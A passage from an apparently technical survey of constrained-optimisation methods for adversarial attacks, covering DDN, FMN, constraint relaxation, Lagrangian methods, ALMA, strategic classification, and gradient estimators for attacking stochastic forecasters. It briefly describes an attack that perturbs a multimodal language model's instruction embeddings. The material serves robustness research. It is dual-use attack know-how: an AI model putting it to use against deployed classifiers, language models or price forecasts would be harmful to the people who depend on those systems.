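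The gradient also shrinks near the boundary. A small change in w moves a pixel by half as much at w = 0, by about 4% as much at w = 2 and by less than 0.1% as much at w = 4. A fully black or white pixel corresponds to an infinite w, so the search has to start slightly inside the range. As with projection, the change of variables handles only one of the constraints, so Carlini and Wagner still needed a penalty for the constraint on the outcome.

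### Adjusting the radius separately from the direction

Projection can also serve the smallest-noise problem if the algorithm changes the limit as it goes. Rony and colleagues built their 2018 attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), on this idea. The gradient decides the direction of the perturbation, and a yes-or-no test decides its length:

1. If the current image still has its original label, multiply the radius ε by 1.05. If the label has changed, multiply it by 0.95.
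2. Take a step along the gradient of the loss, scaled to a set length.
3. Rescale the perturbation to have length exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to their range and round them to 256 levels.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation it found that changed the label. The radius starts at 1, and the step length falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

In the linear example, the direction is right from the first step, so only the radius has to change. After 15 steps it reaches 2.08 and the score is negative, so the attack succeeds. The radius then drops to 1.97, which is too short, and rises to 2.07, which succeeds again. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, each such pair of steps shrinks the radius by 0.25%. After 45 steps, without using a penalty weight, the method has found a successful perturbation of length 2.002, close to the exact minimum of 2.

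This avoids most of the computation that the Carlini–Wagner attack requires. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 steps of DDN took about ten minutes and succeeded on 99.6%, with a mean perturbation length of 0.38. The full Carlini–Wagner search took more than 35 hours and had a mean length of 0.47. DDN's advantage is largest when few steps are allowed. In the MNIST test with the hardest target labels, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 69.9% of images within 100 steps, while DDN succeeded on all of them. The full Carlini–Wagner search still found slightly shorter perturbations on MNIST, with a mean of 1.40 for untargeted attacks, compared with 1.46 for 100 steps of DDN.

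DDN is also fast enough to use during training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against DDN, and it kept 67.6% accuracy under ℓ2 noise of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This comparison gives DDN an advantage, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against ℓ∞ noise rather than ℓ2 noise.

Rescaling to an exact length suits the ℓ2 norm but works poorly for norms that favour changes to a few pixels, because it makes a good direction harder to find. FMN, the attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, therefore projects onto the whole ball, which leaves perturbations shorter than the radius unchanged. This extends the method to ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed components, and projecting onto its ball keeps the largest components and sets the others to zero.

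FMN also chooses its first radii differently. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from a linear approximation:

ε = ‖δ‖ + (score gap) / (norm of the gap's gradient).

The gradient is measured in the dual of the norm on δ, which is ℓ2 for ℓ2 and ℓ1 for ℓ∞. In the linear example, the estimate is 0 + 10/5 = 2, which is the correct radius at the first step. After the first success, FMN grows and shrinks the radius as DDN does, but by a percentage that decays towards 0.01%, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. Whenever FMN shrinks the radius, it caps the new value at the length of its best solution so far.

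FMN also did well at the task PGD is designed for, changing the label within a fixed limit. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, it succeeded on 65.8% against ResNet18, compared with 61.7% for PGD. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, the figures were 38.4% and 31.4%. Across two networks and three norms, FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. The two attacks also differ in their step sizes, so these results do not isolate the effect of the moving radius.

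### Widening the limit for a time

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, designed an attack that leaves the allowed set on purpose. Their Constraint Relaxation Attack solves the fixed-limit problem for ℓ∞ noise in cycles of 30 steps. The extra allowance equals the step size, which is ε/2 in the first cycle and halves in each later one. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the first two cycles use these limits:

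| Steps within the cycle | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 12/255 | 10/255 |
| 11–20 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 21 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| 22–30 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

The single tight step near the end acts as a partial restart because it pulls the perturbation back from the boundary. At every iteration, the program also clips a copy of the perturbation to the original limit and tests that copy. It returns only a copy that passes, so any perturbation it returns is within the limit.

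Why leaving the set can help is easiest to see on an invented loss with two components, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

L = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 4·max(0, 1.25 − δ₁)·max(0, 1 − 2|δ₂|).

The last term creates a trench of low loss around δ₂ = 0, which becomes shallower as δ₁ grows and disappears at δ₁ = 1.25, just outside the limit. A search that begins on the negative side of the trench ends near (1, −0.5), where the loss is 1.5. The best allowed point is (1, 1), with a loss of 3, but to reach it the search would have to pass through (1, 0), where the loss is only 1. If the limit is widened to 1.5, the search moves to δ₁ = 1.5, past the end of the trench, where δ₂ can rise freely. Clipping the result to the original limit gives (1, 1).

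Pan and colleagues similarly argue that widening the limit lets the search escape local optima. They add that adversarial training prepares a model only for noise within the limit, so larger noise may expose weaknesses that the attack can still exploit after clipping. Their third argument is that in n dimensions, a limit 1.5 times as large encloses 1.5ⁿ times the volume, but this is weaker because a gradient search follows one path and does not sample the volume.

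They compared the attack with AutoAttack on 105 defended models from the public benchmark RobustBench. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of two versions of Auto-PGD and two other attacks. The new attack produced a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the models. It used on average 38 times fewer forward passes (runs of the model) and 16 times fewer backward passes (gradient computations).

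The widening explains only a small part of this. When Pan and colleagues switched off only the widening, robust accuracy on six leading models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points. On the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 73.59% to 73.71%, the same as under AutoAttack. Adding the widening to AutoAttack's own Auto-PGD component lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 points on one model and 0.05 on another.

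Much of the new attack's reduction in computation comes from comparing it with AutoAttack, which is an ensemble of attacks. On one model, AutoAttack used 5,344 forward passes per image. Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack that searches randomly without gradients, uses 3,873 when run on its own. On two models, the new attack used about 3.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.6 times fewer backward passes than the AutoAttack component that needs the least computation.

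The small gain appears to be real. On one model, the new attack succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, and for 10 of the images, every run failed.

### Where projection stops

All of these methods depend on a quick way to find the nearest allowed point. Liang and colleagues note that no formula exists for most distances other than ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, even for similar ones such as ℓ1.5. Perceptual distances, which are designed to match what people notice, are harder still. A common kind compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images, so the set of images within a given distance can have a complicated, non-convex shape. Finding the nearest point in that set is then itself a constrained optimisation problem, which PGD would have to solve at every step.

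Clipping each feature to its own range can break rules that link features, such as a rule that one column of a table must equal the product of two others. The program then needs a separate repair step.

The outcome constraint has no simple projection either, because it involves the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues can project only onto a linear approximation of the boundary, so their attack has to repeat the step. An exact projection would make the attack unnecessary, because projecting δ = 0 onto the set of perturbations that change the label would solve the smallest-noise problem directly.

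## How do Lagrange multipliers and dual updates enforce a constraint?

A multiplier method uses only the value and gradient of the constraint function, without needing a formula for the nearest feasible point, so it can also handle the outcome constraint. It resembles the fixed weighted sum, objective + c·s, but the algorithm changes the weight during the search, depending on whether the constraint currently holds.

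### The Lagrangian

For an objective f(δ) and a constraint s(δ) ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is

ℒ(δ, λ) = f(δ) + λ·s(δ), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. A problem with several constraints has one such term per constraint, each with its own multiplier. The multiplier of an equality constraint may also be negative, because the constraint function can be above or below its target value.

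For a fixed δ, the maximum of ℒ over λ ≥ 0 depends on the sign of s(δ). If s(δ) is positive, ℒ grows without bound as λ grows. If s(δ) is negative, any positive λ lowers ℒ, so the maximum is f(δ), reached at λ = 0. If s(δ) is zero, ℒ equals f(δ) for every λ. The maximum is therefore f(δ) for a feasible perturbation and infinity for an infeasible one. Minimising this maximum over δ is the original constrained problem, because even a violation of 0.001 makes the maximum infinite, whereas a fixed weight of 1 would add only 0.001 to f(δ).

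A program cannot work with infinite values, so multiplier methods reverse the order. They first minimise over δ for a given λ, which defines the dual function

q(λ) = minimum over δ of f(δ) + λ·s(δ),

and then look for the λ that makes q largest. For a feasible δ, the term λ·s(δ) is zero or negative, so q(λ) can never exceed the best feasible objective.

In the linear example, with f = ½‖δ‖² and s = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, f + λs is smallest at δ = −λ(3, 4), which gives q(λ) = 10λ − 12.5λ². At λ = 0.2, q is 1.5, so every successful perturbation has a length of at least √3 ≈ 1.73. The maximum of q is 2, at λ = 0.4, and it equals the exact optimum. The maximum of q always equals the optimum for convex problems that meet some regularity conditions.

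### The dual update

The slope of q at λ is the constraint value at the minimising δ, which here is 10 − 25λ. Gradient ascent on q therefore raises the multiplier while the constraint fails and lowers it when there is slack:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·s(δ)).

This is the dual update, and η is the dual step size. With η = 0.02 and exact minimisation over δ, the linear example goes as follows.

| Dual updates so far | λ | δ | Score |
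|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (−0.9, −1.2) | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.35 | (−1.05, −1.4) | 1.25 |
| Limit | 0.4 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 |

Each update multiplies the score by 1 − 25η, which is one half here. With η = 0.04, a single update brings the score to zero. With η = 0.06, the score goes 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 and converges to zero. Every positive dual step below 0.08 leads to the same solution, whereas only one fixed weight, 0.4, does. Larger dual steps don't converge. At η = 0.1, for example, λ alternates forever between 0 and 1, and the score between 10 and −15.

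For a neural network, exact minimisation after every change of λ would take far too long. The usual shortcut alternates single steps, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe it:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η·s(δ))
2. δ ← δ − α·(∇f(δ) + λ·∇s(δ))

Here α is the step size for the perturbation. The second line is an ordinary gradient step on a weighted sum, with the current λ as the weight. The first line adds almost no computation, because the program already has the value of s. General solvers such as sequential quadratic programming also estimate multipliers, but they solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

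The shortcut can make the search oscillate, even on the linear example. With α = 0.1, η = 0.02 and a start from zero, the multiplier rises as long as the score is positive, passing 0.4 at the third step and reaching 0.97 at the eighth, when the attack first succeeds. The perturbation then keeps growing until its length is 2.96 and the score is −4.8. By now λ is falling, and at step 22 the perturbation is too short again. Each swing is about half as large as the one before, so the search settles slowly at the exact solution.

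### Adding a squared penalty

An augmented Lagrangian combines the multiplier term with a squared penalty. For an inequality constraint and a penalty weight c, it is

f(δ) + [max(0, λ + c·s)² − λ²] / (2c).

The formula comes from turning the inequality into an equality. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) do this for their own attack by writing the constraint as s + θ = 0, with a slack variable θ ≥ 0. They add λ(s + θ) and ½c(s + θ)² to the objective f, then set θ to its best value, max(0, −s − λ/c). When λ + c·s is positive, the result equals f + λs + ½cs². When s is below −λ/c, the added term is constant, so moving deeper into the feasible region doesn't reduce it further.

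The classical procedure dates from papers that Hestenes and Powell published in 1969. It minimises the augmented Lagrangian over δ, replaces λ by max(0, λ + c·s), and repeats. In the linear example the minimum has a score of (10 − 25λ)/(1 + 25c). With c = 1:

| Round | λ before | Score at the minimum | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.0148 | 0.3994 |
| 3 | 0.3994 | 0.0006 | 0.4000 |

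The first round uses λ = 0, so it is the same as using the squared penalty alone. Each later round divides the violation by 26, while the condition number stays at 26. Reducing the violation to 0.0006 with the squared penalty alone would require a weight of about 700, which would raise the condition number to about 17,600.

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian explains why c can stay finite. It is

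∇f(δ) + max(0, λ + c·s)·∇s(δ),

so λ + c·s is the effective weight on the constraint. At the solution this weight must be 0.4, because only then do the two gradients cancel. The squared penalty alone has an effective weight of c·s, which is zero on the boundary. Once λ itself is 0.4, the violation can be zero for any c. The multiplier updates thus find the safety margin, λ/c, that the squared penalty lacks.

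Nishad and colleagues point out that the squared term steers the search towards feasible points while the multiplier estimates are still poor. According to Rony and colleagues, many implementations also raise c, typically by a factor between 2 and 100, when the violation has not fallen enough since the last round.

### What can fail when the problem is not convex

The largest value of the dual function can be lower than the best feasible objective, and the difference is called the duality gap. The earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2, has such a gap. For every λ, the Lagrangian cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) is lowest at one of the two ends of the interval, so q(λ) is the smaller of 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ. The largest value of q is 0.5, at λ = 1, while the best feasible objective is 0.866.

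Dual updates with exact minimisation therefore never find the solution, x = π/6. While λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, so λ rises. When λ passes 1, the minimum jumps to 0, where the constraint has slack, and λ falls again. Ramirez and colleagues report that alternating single gradient steps do not converge on this problem either.

The squared term can fix this. At π/6, with the correct multiplier, the second derivative of the augmented Lagrangian is 0.75c − 1.155, so the solution becomes a local minimum once c exceeds 1.54. Starting from c = 10 and λ = 0, three rounds of exact minimisation give sin x = 0.569, 0.486 and 0.502, approaching 0.5. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recall the general theorem that some finite weight is large enough for every strict local solution that meets certain regularity conditions. The required weight depends on the curvature at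 the solution, which the user does not know in advance.

The theorem covers only points near the solution, so a search that starts elsewhere can get stuck. At x = π/2, sin x is flat, so no value of λ creates a slope that would move the search away. A local search that starts there with c = 10 stays there, while λ grows by 5 in every round. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no point satisfies the constraint. It can also mean, as here, that feasible points exist but the local search cannot reach them.

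Even a search that converges may satisfy the constraint only in the limit. In the linear example with η = 0.02, the score after n updates is 10/2ⁿ, which is always positive, so none of the perturbations changes the label. The score comes within a tolerance of 0.01 after ten updates. An attacker can deal with this by aiming slightly past the boundary. If the constraint is s ≤ −0.01, the tenth update brings the score just below zero, and the perturbation is longer than necessary by at most 0.002. Nishad and colleagues use a margin of about 0.0001. If the outcome is an expected value, the program can only estimate s from samples, so the dual updates are noisy.

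### Dual optimistic ascent

Another way to reduce the swings is to change only the dual update. Dual optimistic ascent adds a term for the latest change in the violation, where sₜ is the constraint value at step t:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·sₜ + ω·(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)).

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative, so λ rises more slowly and overshoots less. Control engineers call this rule proportional-integral (PI) control. Adding up the updates shows that, apart from a constant, λ is η times the sum of all violations so far (the integral part) plus ω times the current violation (the proportional part).

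Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that this is equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian method. In the augmented version with single steps, the multiplier is η times the sum of past violations, and the effective weight on the constraint gradient is the multiplier plus c times the current violation. If ω = c and the starting multipliers differ by (c − η)·s₀, both methods use the same effective weight and so take the same steps.

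The linear example confirms this for α = 0.1, η = 0.02 and c = ω = 0.2, with the augmented method starting at λ = 0 and the optimistic one at λ = 1.8.

| Step | Augmented method: λ | Augmented method: λ + c·s | Optimistic method: λ | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 1.71 |

From about the tenth step, the score falls by roughly 9% per step, and it never crosses zero. With the same step sizes, the plain Lagrangian updates took it down to −4.8.

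For equality constraints, the two methods always match in this way with any first-order optimiser for δ, including Adam, a variant of gradient descent. For inequalities, the paths can differ because the methods cut off negative values at different places. (In the linear example, no values are cut off.) Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for inequalities, both methods converge locally to the same solutions with suitable step sizes and under regularity conditions. If ω is large enough, these include every strict local solution, and the oscillations near each one disappear. If ω is too large, the problem becomes badly conditioned, as it does with a large c.

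The equivalence holds only if the program takes one gradient step on δ per dual update. If it takes several, the later steps of the optimistic method minimise the plain Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. In the cosine problem, that would move x towards one of the ends. The equivalence also fails for Newton-type steps, which use second derivatives, because the plain Lagrangian lacks the curvature that the squared term adds. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend an explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

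Their own experiments are small. They minimised ½x² subject to eˣ = e, starting from x = 2, and the two methods followed identical paths to x = 1. They then took a rule for raising c and applied it to ω, doubling ω whenever the violation had not shrunk by at least 1%, which reduced the multiplier's overshoot. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution with PI control at every limit they tried.

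### The ALMA attack

In 2020, Rony and colleagues applied these ideas to adversarial attacks with the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They found the classical procedure too slow because each round needs its own minimisation and a stopping test, while a typical attack has only a few hundred iterations in total. ALMA therefore updates the perturbation and the multiplier together.

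The constraint is d < 0, where d is the score gap divided by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat image with scores 3.1, 2.4 and −0.5, d = 0.7/3.6 = 0.194. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute d.
2. Compute a new multiplier estimate, the slope at d of a penalty function P.
3. Smooth it. In runs of 1,000 iterations, the new λ is 90% of the old λ plus 10% of the estimate. In runs of 100, each counts for half.
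4. Take a gradient step on distance + P(d), and clip the pixels to their range.
5. After every tenth iteration, multiply the penalty weight c by 1.2 if no perturbation has succeeded so far and d has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check.

At the end, the program returns the successful perturbation with the smallest distance.

The penalty function is

P(d) = λd + λcd² + c²d³/6 for d ≥ 0, and λd/(1 − cd) for d < 0.

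The penalty function's slope at d = 0 is λ, so the multiplier doesn't change on the boundary. Both λ and c start at 1. For the cat image, the slope at d = 0.194 is 1.41. The new λ is 90% of the old λ plus 10% of this slope, or 1.04. At d = −0.2 the slope would be 0.69, so λ would fall.

The standard squared form would give an estimate of only 1.19 for the cat image. Rony and colleagues preferred the steeper function because λ grew too slowly with the standard one. The attack then kept failing, which triggered step 5 and raised c. A higher c makes it easier to find an adversarial example but tends to make the final perturbation longer.

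The step size is also set for each image so that the first step changes the distance by a preset amount, 0.1 for the ℓ2 norm. It stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

Smoothing matters because λ now reacts to every iterate. On one MNIST image, λ spiked regularly without smoothing. During each spike, the penalty outweighed the distance and the perturbation grew. The final perturbation had a length of 2.13 without smoothing and 1.71 with it. This is a single example, but it shows the same overshooting as the linear problem.

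The next table compares ALMA with other attacks of the time under the ℓ2 norm. It lists the median perturbation length, with the success rate in brackets. Both are geometric means over four networks for MNIST and three for each of the other datasets. The last column gives the number of gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
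| Carlini–Wagner, 9 weights × 10,000 steps | undefined (40.20%) | 0.40 (100%) | 0.57 (99.83%) | 78,079 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.61 (99.83%) | 0.42 (100%) | 0.50 (99.87%) | 1,000 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 1.77 (96.02%) | 0.40 (99.83%) | 0.36 (99.63%) | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over ε | 2.52 (99.98%) | 0.38 (100%) | 0.34 (100%) | 5,321 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1.61 (100%) | 0.38 (100%) | 0.35 (100%) | 1,000 |

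ALMA matched or beat the Carlini–Wagner penalty attack on all three datasets while using about 1% as many gradient computations. The penalty attack's 40% on MNIST comes from one network, trained with a method that bounds the effect of noise, where the attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of the images. It nearly always succeeded on the other three networks.

The results are closer when ALMA is compared with attacks designed for a single norm. With only 100 steps on MNIST, ALMA's median was 2.38 and DDN's was 1.86, so the multiplier apparently needs time to settle. Under the ℓ1 norm on ImageNet, ALMA succeeded on every image with a median of 12.10. FMN's median was 7.58, although it failed on 6% of the images.

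ALMA's main advantage is that it works with any distance that has a usable gradient, including perceptual distances. Rony and colleagues tested it with CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference where values below 1 are generally imperceptible. On ImageNet, ALMA reached a median of 0.63, compared with 1.39 for a Carlini–Wagner-style penalty attack that used more than five times as many gradients. With LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features, ALMA reached lower distances on ImageNet (0.0113 against 0.0207), but the penalty attack did better on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060), using more than six times the computation.

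### A limit on perceived similarity

Multipliers can enforce the noise limit instead of the outcome. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, limited the loss of structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images and falls as their brightness, contrast or structure diverge. The score is the product of one factor for average brightness and another for contrast and structure. This product is awkward to optimise, so they set a separate lower limit on each factor. Two further constraints keep the search in the region where each limit, taken alone, defines a convex set.

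This gives four constraints, each with a multiplier that starts at zero. The program takes a gradient descent step on δ, clips the pixels, and then updates the multipliers with Adam. A hinge penalty, rather than a constraint, pushes the label to change. Hameed and György still had to search for the penalty's weight, trying nine values with 1,000 iterations each.

The attack succeeded on almost every image against an adversarially trained MNIST network, and the similarity never fell below 0.5. PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 succeeded on 7% of images, though this comparison favours the new attack, which had no ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images against each of three defended networks.

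Hameed and György acknowledge that the method has no guarantee because the problem is not convex, and in their experiments the limits did not always hold. On CIFAR-10 they required both factors to be at least 0.99, which implies a similarity of at least 0.98. Against the strongest of the three defences, 0.65% of the successful images had a similarity below 0.7. The share was 4.5% for an attack that penalises the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms instead. An attacker who treats the similarity limit as a hard constraint would have to check each image and discard those that break it.

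### People who change their features to obtain a decision

The smallest-noise problem also describes people who adjust their own data to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan. Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a known classifier and how to train classifiers that stay accurate when they do. In the standard model, a person with features x chooses new features z to maximise the decision, which is +1 or −1, minus the cost of the change. Moving from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so nobody makes a change that costs more than 2.

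Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, restate this as a constrained problem, with h for the classifier's score and γ for a small margin:

minimise cost(x, z) subject to h(z) ≥ γ and cost(x, z) ≤ 2.

The method gives each of the two constraints a multiplier and alternates gradient steps on z with dual updates. It then checks both constraints and returns the original x if either fails, so any change it reports is one that a person could profitably make. The check also allows a fair comparison between two methods that both apply it, because the one that finds more such changes is closer to the true best response.

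An earlier method maximises h(z) − cost(x, z), a fixed weighted sum. For a linear classifier with a squared Euclidean cost, it moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction, however far they are from the boundary, so some people move further than they need to and others don't reach it. On a two-dimensional example with a linear classifier, the multiplier method reproduced the exact best response.

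On nine real datasets, the multiplier method found more people who could change their decision than the weighted sum did in every test with a linear classifier and in eight of nine with a small neural network. On a set of credit records, the neural network's share was 20.9% with multipliers and 5.0% with the weighted sum. The exception was a dataset about employees, where the share was 15.6% with multipliers and 17.3% with the weighted sum.

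Geary and colleagues also used the multipliers to train more robust classifiers. At the solution of the constrained problem, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero and each multiplier times its constraint function is zero. Differentiating these equations shows how a person's best response shifts when the classifier's weights change, so training can account for that shift. Against people who respond strategically, the resulting networks had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on seven of the nine datasets.

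## How is an expected outcome attacked when it can only be sampled?

The attacks described so far use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, which backpropagation computes exactly for a classifier. When the outcome is the expected value of a random output, the attacker has to estimate both the value and its gradient from samples.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasters that follow DeepAR, a design that Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. A recurrent neural network keeps a summary, h, of all the values so far and uses it to compute the mean μ(h) and standard deviation σ(h) of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The program draws the next value at random from that distribution and feeds it back into the network.

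One step ahead, the expected value is simply μ(h). Two steps ahead, it is already an integral of μ(h) over every value the model might have drawn at the first step, and each further step adds another integral. In place of a formula, the program uses the average of the statistic χ over L sampled sequences:

E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ χ(yˡ).

This average can't be differentiated directly with respect to δ, because the sampled sequences are fixed numbers and δ affects only the distribution they came from. One estimator is therefore based on how δ changes the probability of each sequence, and another on how δ would change each sequence if the random draws stayed the same.

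### The score-function estimator

Write q(y; δ) for the probability density of the sequence y when the input is x + δ. Then

∇E[χ(y)] = ∫ χ(y) ∇q(y; δ) dy = ∫ χ(y) q(y; δ) ∇log q(y; δ) dy = E[χ(y) ∇log q(y; δ)].

The first equality takes the gradient inside the integral, and the second uses ∇log q = ∇q/q. The result is again an expectation over q, so the program can estimate it from samples:

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ χ(yˡ) ∇log q(yˡ; δ).

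Statisticians call ∇log q the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's scores. Reinforcement learning researchers call the estimator REINFORCE. A step in the direction of the gradient it estimates makes sequences with a high χ more probable.

The estimator works for a forecaster because it differentiates only log q, not χ, and log q has a formula even though E[χ(y)] does not. The density q of a sequence is the product of one Gaussian density per time step, so log q is a sum that backpropagation can differentiate.

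Taking the gradient inside the integral is not always valid. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give an example where y is uniform between 0 and θ. Its mean is θ/2, so the true gradient with respect to θ is ½, but the estimator's average is −½. The estimator includes the fall in density as θ grows but leaves out the widening of the range, an error that does not arise with a Gaussian because its range has no edge.

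### The reparametrisation estimator

The other approach writes the random output as a differentiable function of δ and of noise ξ whose distribution doesn't depend on δ. For the Gaussian forecaster, each value becomes

yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + σ(hᵢ)·ξᵢ,

where the ξᵢ are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program draws all of them first and holds them fixed. The whole sequence is then an ordinary function of the input, y = g(δ, ξ), and backpropagation can follow the effect of δ through every value that the model feeds back. The estimator averages the gradients of the individual runs:

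∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ ∇χ(g(δ, ξˡ)).

### Comparing the two on one Gaussian

The difference in precision is easiest to see with a single output y drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. If χ(y) = y, then E[χ(y)] = μ, and the true gradient with respect to μ is 1.

The gradient of the log-density is y − μ, so one sample of the score-function estimator is y(y − μ). Substituting y = μ + ξ gives μξ + ξ², which has mean 1, the correct gradient, and variance μ² + 2. At μ = 3 the variance is 11, so the standard error with L samples is √(11/L), and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,100 samples. With reparametrisation, the derivative of y = μ + ξ with respect to μ is 1 for every ξ, so one sample gives the exact gradient.

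The variance is zero only because χ is linear. The table gives the variance per sample at μ = 3 for this statistic and three others.

| χ(y) | True gradient | Score-function variance | Reparametrisation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| y² | 6 | 222 | 4 |
| cos 5y | about 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 if y > 3, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0, but the estimate is always 0 |

For the cosine, reparametrisation is the noisier method because it multiplies by the slope of χ, which ranges from −5 to 5. Mohamed and colleagues report the same reversal for functions that vary quickly. Their bound on the reparametrisation variance depends on how steep χ is, not on the number of parameters.

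The score-function estimator gets noisier as sequences get longer. Suppose the forecaster draws ten independent values from N(μ, 1), with μ = 3, and χ is the last one. The first nine have no influence on χ, but their terms in ∇log q still multiply it. This raises the estimator's variance from 11 for a single draw to 101 for ten, while reparametrisation remains exact.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from χ removes much of this noise. The estimator stays correct on average because the mean of ∇log q is zero. In the single-value example, the variance becomes (μ − b)² + 2, so setting b = 3 reduces it from 11 to 2. The attacker then needs 200 samples instead of 1,100. For the ten-value sequence, the variance drops from 101 to 11. The attacker doesn't know the best baseline but can use, for each sample, the average of χ over the other samples.

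### When reparametrisation is not available

The last row of the table covers a trader whose order executes only above a certain price. The probability of crossing the threshold depends on μ. But for fixed noise, a tiny change in μ almost never moves y across the threshold, so the derivative of each run is zero. More samples don't help, because they all give the same wrong derivative. The score-function estimator handles this case without modification.

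An attacker can also replace the jump with a steep ramp, but this makes the gradient estimate noisier. With a ramp of width 0.1 centred on the threshold, only about 4% of the samples fall on the ramp, and each contributes a slope of 10. The variance is about 3.8, eleven times that of the score-function estimator, and it grows as the ramp gets steeper.

Ordinary reparametrisation also fails for discrete outputs such as words, since a word can't change by a small amount. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) faces both obstacles. It attacks a language model that answers questions about images and is graded by an automatic check, which the paper treats as non-differentiable. The attack perturbs the vectors that represent the instruction in an attempt to lower the expected grade. At each of four steps, it samples four answers, uses the average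 grade of the other three as each answer's baseline, and projects the perturbation back onto an ℓ2 ball. The paper uses the attack for robustness training, and running it once every four model updates adds about 25% to the running time. The experiments don't establish that the attack adds robustness beyond training on varied instruction templates.

Mixtures of several Gaussians, which can represent a forecast with two separate peaks, fall in between. Drawing from a mixture involves a random choice of component, which has no derivative. For a one-dimensional output, Mohamed and colleagues describe a way around this that needs only the cumulative distribution function F and the density p:

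∂y/∂θ = −(∂F/∂θ) / p.

For the mean of a single Gaussian, ∂F/∂μ = −p, so the formula gives 1, as before. The program can draw y by any method and use the formula only for the derivative.

### Attacks on price and electricity forecasts

Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared both estimators in 2020, in what they believed to be the first attack on forecasters that output a sequence of distributions. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes studies of attacks on forecasters as still relatively limited. Early attacks mostly adapted image methods by replacing the classification loss with a squared error.

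Dang-Nhu and colleagues had relaxed the hard equality between the output and a target t to a distance between E[χ(y)] and t, to be minimised within a noise limit. They considered even this problem very difficult, so in practice they minimised a fixed weighted sum,

‖δ‖ + c·distance(E[χ(y)], t),

for a range of weights c and kept the best result whose noise was within the limit. The noise limit thus acts as a filter on finished attacks. A larger c brought the forecast closer to the target but made the perturbation longer.

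Each attack on share-price forecasts used nine weights, from 0.01 to 1,000,000. Each weight had its own run of 1,000 steps with 50 sampled sequences per step, so one attack required 450,000 sampled forecasts. Each attack on electricity forecasts used 18 weights between 0.1 and 300, and a batch of 256 attacks took about three hours on one graphics card.

The price data covered companies in the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2000. The model read 241 daily prices and predicted the next ten. Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured the noise by dividing each change by the price it altered and taking the ℓ2 norm of the results. A noise limit of 0.1 allows a 10% change to one price or a change of about 0.64% to all 241. They also used projection to keep prices positive.

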